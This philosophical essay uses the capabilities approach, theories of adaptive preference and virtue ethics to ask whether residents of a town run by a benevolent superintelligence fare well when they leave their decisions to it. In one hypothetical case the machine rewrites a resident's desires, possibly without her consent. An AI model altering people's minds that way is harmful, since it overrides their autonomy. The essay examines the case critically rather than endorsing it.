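Farida still has the judgment she had as a magistrate, but she leaves every decision to the machine. Hedonists would ask how pleasant her life is, and Mill would ask her to compare it with her life as a magistrate. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would first ask what she is able to do and to be. Their capabilities approach gives weight to opportunities that people never take up. It therefore gives a reason to think Farida is better off than Arthur, who has lost his judgment, without assuming that Joan is better off than Farida.

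Sen introduced the capability approach in 1979 because he thought economists were measuring the wrong things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* gives the example of a woman without legs who owns a bicycle. She can't use it for transport, even if she happens to find it delightful. Neither a list of her possessions nor a survey of her feelings would show that she lacks transport.

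A functioning is something a person actually does or is, such as travelling or being well nourished. It need not take effort, and Nussbaum's *Creating Capabilities* (2011) includes lying peacefully in the grass. A capability is the real opportunity to achieve a functioning if one chooses. A legal right may not provide that opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but no way to get to the nearest polling station, 200 kilometres away.

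Sen compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both go without food, so they have the same functioning in terms of nourishment, but only the person fasting could eat. Sen also suggests describing functionings more finely, so that fasting means choosing to starve when one has other options. On that description, the two people differ in what they do as well as in what they could do.

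Farida resembles the person who fasts and Arthur the one who starves, except that Arthur isn't hungry. The comparison is slightly too generous to Farida, because people decide to fast, whereas she just never bothers to overrule the machine, which is more like forgetting lunch. She has the capability either way, but Sen's finer description applies to her only if she has chosen not to use it.

### Well-being and agency

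Sen separates a person's well-being from her agency, by which he means her pursuit of whatever goals she has reason to value, even if they do nothing for her own well-being. For each, he asks what she has achieved and what she is free to achieve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who gives up a promising career to fight for global justice, in dangerous places and without a steady income. She looks quite different on Sen's four measures:

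| | Achievement | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | How well her own life goes, which is worse than it could have been | The good lives open to her, including the career she turned down |
| Agency | How far she succeeds in making the world more just | Her freedom to pursue that goal, even at her own expense |

A benevolent superintelligence can do much for well-being achievement, and it keeps all four residents healthy and safe. Agency freedom is harder to supply because it requires a person to have goals of her own. Nell has none, so she would gain nothing from a chance to fight for something. Farida could take up a cause tomorrow, but she would find few in a town where the machine already takes care of everything.

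### What a real option requires

Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate powers that make later development possible. Internal capabilities are developed traits and abilities, such as critical thinking or public speaking. A combined capability is an internal capability together with the social, political and economic conditions for using it. Someone who has learned to argue about politics but lives under censorship has the internal capability without the combined one.

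A society can also fail in the opposite way, by leaving people free to criticise the government but not educating them well enough to do it. Nussbaum says these people have neither the internal nor the combined capability, although their society has got something right. Nell is in this position, because nothing in the harbour town forbids her to plan her life, but she has only the basic capability she was born with.

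Nussbaum thinks that a decent society must secure ten central capabilities for everyone, at least up to a threshold. They are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living in relation to other species; play; and control over one's environment. She chooses them by asking what a life worthy of human dignity requires. She doesn't derive them from human nature, because people are also born with powers that aren't worth developing. Nobody wrongs a child by thwarting its capacity for cruelty, or by never teaching it to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on its head. She therefore avoids the perfectionists' problem of deciding which human traits matter. But her case for practical reason depends on the idea of dignity, which she admits is vague.

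Having a lot of one capability can't make up for lacking another. So Nell's health, friends and afternoons of play don't make up for her lack of practical reason, just as fame doesn't make up for a sports star's inability to read.

Nussbaum thinks two capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, should run through all the others. By practical reason she means being able to form a conception of the good and reflect critically on how to plan one's life. If people are well nourished but have no power to plan their own health and nutrition, others are looking after them "the way we take care of infants". That describes Nell, but not Farida, who has the power but doesn't use it. Affiliation includes being able to live with other people and show concern for them, which all four residents can do. It also includes being treated as a person of equal worth, and it is less clear that the machine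 treats any of them that way.

Nussbaum grants that many people with severe cognitive disabilities could probably be satisfied without an education that develops their minds, but she still holds that a society fails to respect the dignity of a child with Down syndrome if it doesn't develop that child's powers through suitable schooling. If contentment doesn't excuse that failure, it is hard to see why it should be an excuse in Nell's case. However, a welfarist could support the same schooling because it may make the children's later lives happier, so the example doesn't force anyone to accept Nussbaum's view.

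She also allows a surrogate to act for people who can't develop enough ability to choose, for instance by voting on their behalf. Nell could have learned to plan with ordinary teaching, so this allowance doesn't justify using the machine as her surrogate instead of teaching her. Arthur's case depends on whether practice would bring his judgment back.

Even Joan falls short on control over one's environment. The political part is being able to participate effectively in the choices that govern one's life, but Joan's council debates a budget the machine has already settled. The material part includes owning property and having the right to seek work on equal terms with others. The residents' right to seek work is empty because nobody needs anyone's work.

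### Benefits that people do nothing to get

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that Sen had overlooked much of what goods do for people. Begon (2015) explains in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being* that Cohen gave the example of food, which nourishes a baby who has done nothing to obtain it and gives the baby more than pleasure. A nutrient drip does the same for a patient, and the eradication of malaria protects people who did nothing to fight it. Cohen called everything that goods do for people "midfare", which includes the capabilities that goods provide, what people achieve by using them, and benefits people receive without acting.

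Cohen's examples leave Sen with a dilemma. If only benefits that people get for themselves count, his approach is too "athletic" about well-being, because it implies that milk does nothing for the baby. If passive benefits count as part of people's freedom, then freedom no longer requires any control. The dilemma is acute in the harbour town, where the machine does most of the choosing and the residents get the benefit. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, notes that when people delegate to AI, the one choosing is generally no longer the one whose welfare is at stake. The first view implies that the machine does Nell no good by keeping her healthy, and the second implies that it makes her freer.

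Sen replied that "athleticism was never intended". He called active choice an important part of living freely, but said that freedom has other aspects too. He argues that eradicating malaria removes the option of living in a malarial area but still adds to people's capability, because it improves the lives they can choose between. He also said that people become freer when something they value comes about, even if they had nothing to do with it.

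This is easier to accept about malaria than about the harbour town. The machine constantly brings about things that Nell values, so Sen would have to say that every well-chosen dinner adds to her freedom. He could still regret that she makes no active choices, but he would have to weigh that against a very large gain in the other aspects of her freedom. Begon agrees with Cohen that this is an odd use of the word "freedom".

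Serena Olsaretti's defence of Sen has a different weakness. She argues that a functioning contributes to a person's well-being only if the person endorses it, and that people are more likely to endorse what they have chosen freely. But by endorsement she means only that nobody forces the functioning on them, and Begon objects that this could include brainwashed or hypnotised people. Olsaretti also considers whether force might sometimes be the better way to secure endorsement, but answers that we lack the information to tell when it would work in the long term. A superintelligence might have that information, so her answer offers the residents little protection.

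Begon replies that Cohen is right about well-being and right that freedom requires control, but that these claims don't conflict, because a theory of what governments owe people needn't be a complete account of what is good for them. Passive benefits make people's lives better, and people can welcome them when they come by luck, but this doesn't mean a government may arrange people's lives without consulting them whenever that would do them good. She thinks public policy should secure people's control over the central parts of their lives.

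Begon applies this even to malaria. Individuals can't each decide whether their shared environment contains the disease, so the people affected should decide together, with equal votes. A person who loses the vote doesn't get what he wanted, but nobody has treated him as unfit to decide. If the government never asks, Begon thinks it insults everyone, including those who would have voted for its programme. She also limits what a majority may do. It might require a harmless vaccination, but probably not one that often causes infertility, because that would take away some people's control over whether to have children.

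This answers Cohen's dilemma, but it won't convince a welfarist. Begon says she offers no independent argument against paternalism and won't try to persuade people who are unmoved by autonomy. Someone who thinks governments should simply make lives go well can accept her distinction and still see no reason to consult Nell.

### Help that depends on goodwill

Sen describes a disabled woman who can leave her house whenever she wants because kind volunteers always help her, and another whose servants have to obey her. He thinks both have the capability to go out. Begon thinks only the second has the kind of freedom that policy should secure, and adds that machines could replace the servants. The first woman's volunteers may stop coming, and she may have to keep their goodwill. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Alexander would give her a legal right to assistance or her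 own adapted vehicle.

Nussbaum also cares about security, an idea she takes from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit. Her example is Vasanti, a woman in Gujarat, India, who lived on a loan from her brothers. They could have called it in or turned her out of the house at any time. She became secure only when she borrowed from SEWA, an association of self-employed women, because she could keep up the payments by working.

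A machine could resemble either the servants or the volunteers. An assistant that Farida commands extends what she can do, as a wheelchair would. The superintelligence in the harbour town lets her overrule it on anything to do with her own life, but if it could withdraw that permission, she would be in the same position as the woman with the volunteers. Mill made this complaint about freedom that subjects hold "on sufferance".

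Begon's two reasons are weaker, however, if the machine is perfectly benevolent, because its goodwill will never run out and the residents don't have to flatter it. Her remaining argument is that people are unfree whenever they depend on someone else's permission, even if they are certain to get it. She takes this idea from the philosopher Philip Pettit and concludes that nobody has capabilities under a dictator, however benevolent. Anyone who objects to such dependence only because rulers usually abuse their power has no reason to accept her conclusion about a ruler that never would.

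Begon demands more than Pettit does in one respect. If a ruler founds a health service and then hands it over to an independent body that he can't influence, Pettit would call the people free, because the ruler can no longer take the service away. Begon thinks they still lack an important freedom, since they had no say in whether to set up the service. By this standard, even if the machine bound itself never to overrule Farida, the residents would still need a say in whether a machine should run the town.

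Control in this sense doesn't always require effort. Begon, following Pettit, holds that a person's preferences can control what happens to her even when she chooses nothing, as when doctors give an unconscious patient a particular treatment because she would prefer it. A machine that brings Nell figs because she likes them might then seem to leave her in control of her meals. Begon avoids this result by requiring people to form their preferences with knowledge of the facts and careful thought. Farida could meet this condition by thinking hard, once, about whether to leave her life to the machine. Nell has never thought hard about anything, so she would first have to develop the faculty.

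### The four residents

Applied to practical reason, the approach gives these results:

| Resident | Functioning | Internal capability | Combined capability | Agency freedom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nell | Makes no plans | Never developed | None | Almost none, as she has no goals to pursue |
| Arthur | Makes no plans | Lost | Lost | Little, as he can't work out how to pursue a goal |
| Farida | Makes no plans | Intact | Can plan her own life | Wide over her own life, narrow over the town |
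| Joan | Plans her own life | Intact | Can plan her own life | Wide over her own life, narrow over the town |

Farida and Joan have the same capabilities, but only Joan uses hers. If a society owes people capabilities, it has given Farida as much as Joan, and what she does with them is up to her. On that view, the important difference is between Farida and Arthur, who lacks those capabilities. Aristotle, who compared unused virtue to sleep, would see an important difference between Farida and Joan.

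Nussbaum says capabilities would be "pointless and idle" if people never used them and slept all through life. In an earlier book, quoted in Begon's *Capabilities for All?* (2017), she similarly says we could hardly applaud a life with "no functioning of any kind". These remarks are about people who never function in any way, so they don't apply to Farida, who eats well, laughs and sees her friends. Nussbaum also thinks that options have value in themselves, because freedom does, and rejects the tradition in economics that values a set of options only by the best use one could make of it.

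Nell and Arthur both lack the capability, but the town may have wronged only Nell. Nussbaum says that destroying children's capabilities is particularly grave and should be off limits. She thinks people can reasonably disagree about whether adults have the right to do things that would destroy their own. Begon reports that in the earlier book, Nussbaum leaned towards interfering when adults want to give up a major capability permanently. Arthur never did anything so definite, since no single decision he handed over cost him his judgment.

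### Can an unused option last?

Farida's place in the table depends on the technology that maintains her judgment. Nussbaum admits that the distinction between internal and combined capabilities isn't sharp. People usually acquire an internal capability through some kind of functioning, and they may lose it if they have no opportunity to function. Farida has the opportunity but doesn't take it, and disuse might affect her in the same way. Experiments on skill loss have not yet shown this for practical reason. If it is true, then without the technology she would slowly end up in Arthur's position, still having the right to overrule the machine but eventually unable to use it.

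She might not notice the change. Someone who last made a serious decision ten years ago may sincerely believe that she could make another. Nussbaum observes that we usually infer a capability from seeing people use it, although someone could be fully able to vote and choose not to. So even people who value only the capability have reason to want it used now and then, because use helps to preserve it and shows whether it is still there. Farida might run her own affairs for one month a year, as a ship's crew holds lifeboat drills. Nussbaum reasons similarly about children, accepting that the state may require them to attend school so that they will have capabilities as adults.

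Neither reason requires anyone to live like Joan, and neither applies if a technology can maintain Farida's judgment and test it while she sleeps. But a combined capability also needs suitable conditions outside the person, including other people's habits. Farida can't sit as a magistrate, for example, if nobody brings a case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can have certain capabilities, such as those for assembly and political speech, only together with others.

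Suppose two hundred residents leave everything to the machine for thirty years, but their judgment stays fully intact. Each could start planning her own life the next morning, but together they might be unable to take back control of the port, because they would no longer know whom to trust with what, or how to settle a disagreement without asking the machine. Joan's council decides nothing, but it may be keeping open Farida's option of taking back that control.

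### Where the approach gives no verdict

Nussbaum can say that the town has wronged Nell by leaving her below the threshold for practical reason. Sen has no such threshold, and he refuses to endorse a fixed list of capabilities drawn up by theorists. He wants the people concerned to decide which capabilities matter, and how much, through public reasoning and democratic procedures. But this method requires people to have practical reason already, so Nell and Arthur could hardly take part in deciding how much practical reason is worth.

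Sen has some protection against a bad outcome, because he asks what people have "reason to value", which may differ from what they do value. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports three readings of this phrase. It may mean what a person has herself reasoned to be valuable, but Nell has never reasoned about it. It may mean what she would value after proper reflection or public discussion, which raises the same problem as informed desires. Or it may mean what is objectively valuable, in which case Sen needs the kind of argument perfectionists have been trying to provide.

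Nussbaum's theory is also limited because it is only a partial theory of justice, which sets a minimum and doesn't cover how to treat inequalities above it. She doesn't give a complete account of what makes lives good, because she wants people with different religions and philosophies to be able to accept the theory. Once Farida and Joan are both above the threshold for practical reason, the theory gives no way to tell which of them has the better life. It also doesn't fix the threshold exactly, because Nussbaum leaves that to each nation. Arthur must be below any sensible threshold because he can't choose between two holidays, but someone who could plan a holiday and not a career might be on either side.

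Sen wants to compare the quality of whole lives, and he counts functionings as well as capabilities. Joan has a functioning that Farida lacks, which might put her ahead, but Farida has more leisure, and people will disagree about how much each is worth. Sen allows for this by accepting incomplete rankings. If people think a unit of literacy is worth somewhere between a fifth and a half of a unit of health, they can all agree that two units of health and one of literacy are better than one of health and two of literacy, without settling the exact weight.

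Whether the same method ranks Joan above Farida depends on how much the town's residents value self-direction relative to leisure. Suppose Joan has two units of self-direction and one of leisure, while Farida has three units of leisure and no self-direction. If every resident thinks a unit of self-direction is worth between two and five units of leisure, Joan's life scores between 5 and 11 and Farida's scores 3, so they all prefer Joan's. If opinions range from half a unit to two, Joan's life scores between 2 and 5, and the two lives stay unranked because the residents disagree. Even a clear answer about which woman is more satisfied wouldn't settle the matter. Sen developed his approach partly because people who have very little often lower their expectations until they are content with it.

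## Does contentment with a passive life settle the matter?

Sen's best-known example of lowered expectations comes from India in 1944, after the Great Bengal Famine. In a survey, 48.5% of widowers called their health ill or indifferent, but only 2.5% of widows did, although the widows suffered more from malnutrition and related illnesses. As Begon explains in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), distributing healthcare according to dissatisfaction would have meant treating the men first. The women were used to giving up their own food for their families, and they expected less.

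Nell doesn't complain either, so her contentment may be just as poor a guide to how well she is living. But Sen could compare what the widows said with how malnourished they were. Nell is in excellent health, and the only thing that might be wrong with her life is her idle faculty. Hedonists and perfectionists disagree about whether that is a loss, so anyone who wants to discount her contentment needs some other reason to distrust it.

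### The fox and the grapes

In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Jon Elster took the idea of an adaptive preference from a fable. A fox can't reach some grapes, so he decides that they are sour and that he never wanted them. Elster uses the fox to challenge utilitarians who judge a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. On their view, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour, even though he thinks so only because he can't have them.

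People often adjust their wants, and usually they are right to. Nussbaum gives the example of a child who dreams of being the best opera singer in the world and grows out of it. In *The Desire For Work As An Adaptive Preference*, Cholbi (2018) points out that even the fox who can't reach the grapes is right to walk away, since he gains nothing by jumping. His mistake is to change his opinion of the grapes without evidence about how they taste. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* says that, on Elster's account, this change happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. A fox who deliberately developed a taste for sweeter, lower-hanging fruit would not have an adaptive preference.

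### Three contented people

Two more residents of the harbour town are as content as Nell. Colin ran the boatyard for thirty years, then spent a winter trying life with and without the machine's guidance. He talked it over with his friends and handed every decision to the machine. Like Farida, he has kept his judgment. Ruth loved running her own life but became miserable once nobody needed anything she did. The machine altered her brain, and now she no longer wants to plan anything and is perfectly happy.

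Ruth's case belongs to what Bostrom calls a "plastic utopia". Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life* describes this as a world where technology can reshape people's bodies and mental states however they like. They could even change their desires with a thought, according to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*. Boredom would then be easy to cure. Technology could also supply the feeling that life is meaningful, so the remaining worry, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's book, is that such feelings might be "objectively wrong". Ruth may have asked for her new desires, or the machine may have given them to her overnight without her consent.

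Elster's account gives surprisingly little reason to fault Nell. The fox wanted the grapes and then turned against them, whereas Nell never wanted to run her own life and so had no disappointment to escape. Cholbi thinks real cases are often more like hers. Women in a society that denies them higher education probably grow up regarding it as unthinkable for people like them, rather than longing for it and then turning against it. Cholbi counts such a preference as adaptive if unjust conditions produced it. Nell's would count only if the machine wronged her by raising her as it did, which Nussbaum would say but a welfarist might deny.

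Colin chose deliberately, like the fox with a taste for lower fruit, but he can't get back everything he gave up. He could start planning his own life again, but nobody will ever need him as they did at the boatyard. If he thinks, "Nobody needs me now, so I may as well rest," he is reasoning well. But if he has persuaded himself that the boatyard never mattered, he may be deceiving himself about his past, even though resting is sensible.

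If Ruth asked for her new desires, she also planned her own change of character, though by drastic means. If she didn't, her desires fit Elster's description of wants shaped by a process that "preempts the choice", even though she never deceived herself.

According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the philosopher Serene Khader thinks adaptive preferences are a problem because they don't lead to flourishing lives, and she rejects the idea that people who have them lack autonomy. Oppressed people often choose reasonably from poor options. A widow who goes hungry so that her children can eat may care more about them than about herself, or may be counting on them to look after her later.

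If basic flourishing includes some practical reason, Nell's preference is suspect on Khader's account, and so is Ruth's, whether or not she asked for it. Colin's is suspect only if flourishing requires people to use practical reason, not just to have it. But these verdicts won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that view of flourishing, such as a hedonist, who thinks Nell is flourishing now.

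Nussbaum also judges preferences by their content. SEWA, the association that lent money to Vasanti, made videos to show women what they could do with their lives. Nussbaum says that nobody would call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide at home all day, so we must already have some idea of what is worth wanting. Begon worries that this is circular. Nussbaum hopes that people with reliable preferences will agree on which capabilities are central, but she counts their preferences as reliable only if they value those capabilities.

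Begon's own test requires people to have had an opportunity before rejecting it, but not to value it. Nell fails because she has never been able to plan her life, and Colin passes. Strangely, Ruth passes too, even if the machine changed her without asking, because she ran her own life for years and remembers it. So experience can't be all that matters. Begon also mentions freedom from external pressure when she explains why we trust someone who chooses to join an austere religious order, and Ruth lacked that freedom if she never asked for the change.

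| What makes a preference suspect | Nell, who grew up passive | Colin, who chose passivity | Ruth, if she asked for new desires | Ruth, if she did not ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious adjustment to what is out of reach (Elster) | Probably sound | Sound, unless he is deceiving himself | Sound | Suspect in spirit, though she did not deceive herself |
| Failure to lead to a flourishing life (Khader) | Suspect | Depends on whether flourishing requires use | Suspect | Suspect |
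| No experience of the alternative (Begon) | Suspect | Sound | Sound | Sound, unless the test also requires freedom from pressure |

### What contentment can still tell us

We can learn very little about the rest of Ruth's life from her happiness. Suppose that, among people with unaltered brains, 90% of those whose lives are going well say they are content, and so do 30% of those whose lives are going badly. If we started with even odds that Ruth's life was going well, hearing that she was content would raise them to three to one. But if the machine has made her content whatever happens, both figures become 100% and the odds stay even. The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* makes a related point about policy. If people's preferences adapt without limit, any policy will satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them can't help us choose between policies.

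Hedonists can accept all of this, because they value Ruth's pleasure for itself and not as a sign that something else is going well. Desire theorists have more trouble, since Ruth's old desire to run her own life raises the same question as Arthur's old wish to stay capable.

A suspect preference may still be correct, since the grapes the fox couldn't reach may really have been sour. Even if Nell's contentment isn't evidence that her life is good, it doesn't follow that her life is bad.

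Begon distinguishes preferences that are a poor guide to what is good for the person who has them from preferences that are a poor guide to what society owes people. The hungry widow's preference may serve her interests well, given her options, and still be no reason to give widows less healthcare. In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice* (2020), Begon holds that only the first kind is irrational. So the town could accept that Nell knows what suits her and still keep teaching children to plan, even though she doesn't miss planning.

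For Begon, what society owes people also depends on what they can reasonably expect in their own time. A sixteenth-century villager had no claim to the standard of health owed to the widows of 1944. By the same reasoning, Nell has a strong claim to an education in planning, because the machine could easily have given her one.

### The insult to disabled people

Many disabled people say that their lives go well. Stramondo (2021) notes in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability* that bioethicists sometimes dismiss such reports as adaptive preferences. Anyone who discounts Nell's contentment risks doing the same.

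The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes made this objection to Nussbaum in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009). As Begon explains it, the capabilities approach treats a physical disability as the lack of a basic good, such as health or bodily integrity. A disabled life then can't be as good as a similar life without the disability, so anyone who prefers the disabled life must have an adaptive preference, which others may ignore. In another paper from the same year, Barnes asks whether a disability makes a life worse or only different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* says that a definition of disability must not settle that question by stipulating that disability is harmful.

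The insult can be direct. A parent who replied to Barnes's 2015 post for *Featured Philosop-her* recalled hearing people argue that the world would be better without the parent's son, whom they had never met.

Barnes and Begon write about physical disability, but the objection is harder to answer when the faculty is practical reason. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities can plan no more of their lives than Nell can. If Nell is deprived because she can't plan, they seem deprived too, however happy they are. The same seems true of a very old woman who can no longer manage her affairs and happily leaves them to her daughter.

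Barnes proposes to trust preferences that come from facts about who a person is, such as her sex, her sexuality or a disability, and to distrust those that come from social wrongs, such as abuse or kidnapping. This explains why we believe a contented deaf woman but not a contented hostage. It works less well for Ruth, because the machine caused her desires but they are now as much a part of her as anyone's sexuality. Begon rejects the distinction on the grounds that people can lack a central capability because of their own bodies as well as because of how others treat them.

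Perfectionists can reply by measuring each person against their own potential. On this view, Nell has missed something because she could have learned to plan, but a man with an intellectual disability who fully uses the abilities he has may have missed nothing.

This avoids the insult, but it requires a limit on what counts as potential. Bostrom's book includes a story, summarised by Astral Codex Ten, in which a rich man leaves his fortune to a space heater. The trustees add an AI to the heater, and it gradually becomes superintelligent. If potential included everything that technology could make of a thing, every space heater and everyone in the harbour town would be deprived. The standard must also depend on what Ruth was like before the machine changed her. Otherwise the machine could remove her potential along with her desires and leave her with nothing unfulfilled.

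Capability theorists can use a threshold instead. Begon argues that people can reach it in different ways, so a deaf or blind person doesn't fall short in using the senses. She cites a writer named Keller, whose world of touch has no colour or sound but "breathes and throbs with life". On this view, many disabled people lack central capabilities only because schools, workplaces and buildings are badly designed. But Begon accepts that some conditions, such as chronic pain and severe paralysis, unavoidably take away a central capability.

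She would not let someone who had adapted to constant pain decide that nobody else is owed freedom from it, though she adds that this person may be perfectly rational and have a worthwhile life. Similarly, a threshold for practical reason isn't insulting to people who plan with help or in unusual ways, but it still implies that people who can't plan at all lack something important.

A third reply separates the value of a life from the worth of the person living it. We can think grief has made a friend's life worse without thinking she matters any less, and perfectionists can say the same about Nell. This answers the charge that they look down on her, but Barnes also objects to ignoring what disabled people say about their own lives. A doctor could regard a patient as an equal and still refuse to believe her when she says her life is good.

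So perfectionists can't treat a missing faculty as proof that someone's contentment is mistaken. Stramondo argues that the leading accounts of adaptive preferences don't support sweeping claims about disabled people's judgments of their own lives either. In Nell's case, the best reply seems to be to measure people against their own potential. This explains why her upbringing matters without implying that everyone with equally little practical reason has suffered the same loss. But this reply works only for people who already accept perfectionism.

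### Is the dislike of passivity adaptive too?

For most of history, hardly anyone could live without working or making decisions, and people may have come to disdain a life of being well looked after because they couldn't have one. Cholbi similarly argues that most people's desire for paid work is an adaptive preference, because they have to take jobs on unfair terms and life without a job is barely thinkable in their culture. Cholbi concludes that governments should give this desire less weight as jobs disappear.

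Cholbi's evidence includes a 2008 study in which 51% of American workers were satisfied with their jobs overall, but fewer than half were "very satisfied" with any of six features, including pay, hours and pensions. He takes this mismatch as a sign of social conditioning, but it is weak evidence because someone can be satisfied with a job without being very satisfied with any part of it. The six features also leave out much that people like about work, such as colleagues and using a skill.

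Cholbi's argument is about jobs, and a person could happily give up her job and still want to run her own life. He even hopes that people will try new ways of living, which takes practical reason. But his point about unthinkable alternatives could also apply to passivity, since few people have ever seriously considered letting someone else make all their decisions.

Bostrom suspects that some of our reactions are of this kind. In the interview with Clearer Thinking, he says that our goals depend on our present situation and wonders whether the dislike of spending time with AI companions is just a generational "hang-up". Another review, Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, applies the same suspicion to Bostrom's own values. It describes them as those of academics in rich Western countries and expresses doubt that people in his utopia would share them.

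By Begon's test, most critics of passivity are in much the same position as Nell. They are rejecting a life they have never tried, since nobody has spent years under a ruler that gets everything right. Khader's account would favour the critics only if practical reason is part of flourishing. Colin has at least tried both lives, but relying on judges who have changed raises other problems.

People who are able to plan can also question their dislike of passivity. They can let the machine decide everything for a year, notice that they feel guilty, and ask whether the guilt makes sense. Nell can't examine her contentment this way without first developing the faculty she lacks, and the machine may have made Ruth's contentment immune to doubt. This difference doesn't show that the critics are right, but it gives anyone who is unsure a reason to keep the ability to judge for themselves, as Colin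 has. He might need it only once every few years, to ask whether he still wants to live this way.

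## Can virtues survive when nobody needs them?

Colin has a use for his judgment, but it is less clear what he would need courage for. Nobody in the harbour town drowns, goes hungry or cheats a neighbour, so people there seem to have little need for courage, generosity or justice. If these virtues are among the best things about human beings, a superintelligence might take them away just by solving the problems that require them.

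A virtue differs from a faculty, since a person can reason brilliantly and still be a coward. Annas (2023) describes a virtue, in Aristotle's sense, as a disposition, aimed at the good, to think, reason, feel and act in certain ways. People develop it through experience, guided by others who already have it. Acting on a virtue uses faculties, so a life with no occasions for virtue would probably leave some faculties unused too.

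### Gods without courage

Near the end of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle asks what the gods could do. He says they would look absurd making contracts and returning deposits. They have no dangers to face and nobody to give money to, and praising them for self-control would be tasteless because they have no bad appetites. He concludes that they must spend their time in contemplation, which means thinking about the truth for its own sake.

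Aristotle doesn't pity the gods for having no need of justice or courage. He thinks contemplation is the best activity for people too, partly because it depends so little on circumstances. A just man needs other people to treat justly, but a philosopher can think alone. Aristotle also expects people who know the truth to pass their time more pleasantly than people who are still looking for it, so he might not mind if people learned everything from a superintelligence. But he adds that a purely contemplative life is too high for a human being, and that justice and courage suit our condition.

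Some later philosophers wanted to leave that condition behind. *Human Nature and Aspiring the Divine* (Malanowski and Baima, 2022) discusses Plotinus, who thought people should try to resemble gods rather than good men. He kept the old names for the virtues of those who succeeded, but redefined courage as having no fear of leaving the body and temperance as not sharing the body's experiences. These definitions seem to preserve the names better than the virtues. We call a woman brave because she risks something she cares about, and someone who no longer cares what happens to her body isn't risking much.

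### Scarcity and human weakness

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagines that nature gives everyone more than they could ever want, without any work. Nobody would divide things into mine and yours, just as nobody does with air now, because anyone who lost something could easily replace it. Justice, by which Hume mainly means respect for property, would be "an idle ceremonial". It would be equally useless if everyone cared about others as much as about themselves. Justice also gives way under extreme scarcity, as when the survivors of a shipwreck seize whatever will keep them alive. Hume concludes that justice belongs to a middle condition, in which goods are fairly scarce and people are fairly selfish.

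Hume doesn't regret that justice would disappear in a land of plenty. He calls it a "cautious, jealous virtue" and expects every other social virtue to increase tenfold there. Aristotle thought a god would have nobody to be generous to, but Hume thinks people who had enough for themselves would be kinder than ever.

The British philosopher Philippa Foot traced virtue to people's weaknesses as well as their circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she held in the 1970s that a virtue is a disposition of the will that benefits other people, and often its possessor, and corrects a bad or dangerous tendency common among people. Courage corrects our tendency to be too afraid, and charity our tendency to care less about other people's good than our own.

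Removing a danger doesn't remove the tendency to be afraid. People who had never been out in a storm might be more timid than sailors, and might need courage just to admit a mistake. Foot also mentions "the unwillingness to accept good things as they come along", a less obvious failing that could become common in the harbour town.

The machine could make Foot's virtues unnecessary only by changing the residents themselves, as it changed Ruth. If human beings were no longer selfish by nature, kindness would have nothing to correct, so it would not be a virtue by Foot's definition. But people would be at least as kind as before, so it is hard to see what they would have lost except a claim to special praise.

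### Limits that make a life human

Nussbaum (1987) argues in *Non-Relative Virtues* that Aristotle starts from areas of life in which nearly everyone has to make choices, then defines each virtue as whatever it takes to choose well in one of them. Courage concerns the fear of death and other serious harm, justice concerns limited resources, and generosity concerns one's own property. Anyone whose life includes such an area must act well or badly in it.

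But an area of life might disappear if conditions changed. Nussbaum takes this objection from Karl Marx, who thought several admired virtues were only responses to a bad economic system and would vanish along with it. She accepts that people could live without private property, and so without the virtues of managing it. She is more sceptical that they could live without courage and justice, because removing one problem often introduces another. Abolishing property, for instance, also takes away people's freedom to give their own things to others.

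Becoming immortal would be a deeper change. Nussbaum thinks an immortal being's values would differ so much from ours that its good would be a separate subject. She also considers some need for food, drink and the help of others essential to a human life. The residents of the harbour town easily meet that condition, since they depend on help more than almost anyone alive today.

In "Transcending Humanity" (1990), Nussbaum argues that much human excellence depends on limits. Her main example comes from the *Odyssey*, in which Odysseus turns down the goddess Calypso's offer of an ageless life with her and sails home to his mortal wife. Goldin (2026) explains in *Human Nature and the Transhuman* that Nussbaum thinks life as Calypso's immortal consort would not be recognisably human. Nussbaum still wants people to improve. In *Of transcendence*, Lele (2012) calls Nussbaum's ideal "transcendence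 by descent", in which people go beyond their own limits without trying to rise above the physical world.

Even if Nussbaum is right, we don't have to keep every limit we now have. Goldin notes that by 2008 Nussbaum was calling longer life a very good thing, as long as it remained a human life and the person wanted it. Nussbaum had also suggested in 1987 that a being without limits would miss the value and beauty of struggling against them. But she says that every form of life is closed to something. That includes ours, so what the residents miss doesn't by itself show that their lives are worse than ours.

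### Should we regret the end of danger?

Nobody keeps disease going so that surgeons can exercise their admirable skill and steadiness, and a lifeboatman who hoped for shipwrecks would be a worse man. Aristotle says that a man who turned his friends into enemies to bring about battles would seem murderous. According to Seen & Unseen, the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas also didn't think courage meant courting danger for its own sake.

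A sea rescuer might still lose something when the wrecks stopped. Perhaps he was at his best in bad weather, and nothing he does at home comes close. A perfectionist can count this as a real loss to him and still think it trivial compared with the lives of people who no longer drown. The example of disease shows that we shouldn't preserve an evil for the sake of a virtue, but not that the virtuous person loses nothing.

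It also differs from the harbour town. Doctors who eliminate one disease can treat another, and they can still be patient and generous at home. In deep redundancy, most occasions for these virtues disappear together. Someone could therefore welcome the end of each danger but be troubled that all of them had ended.

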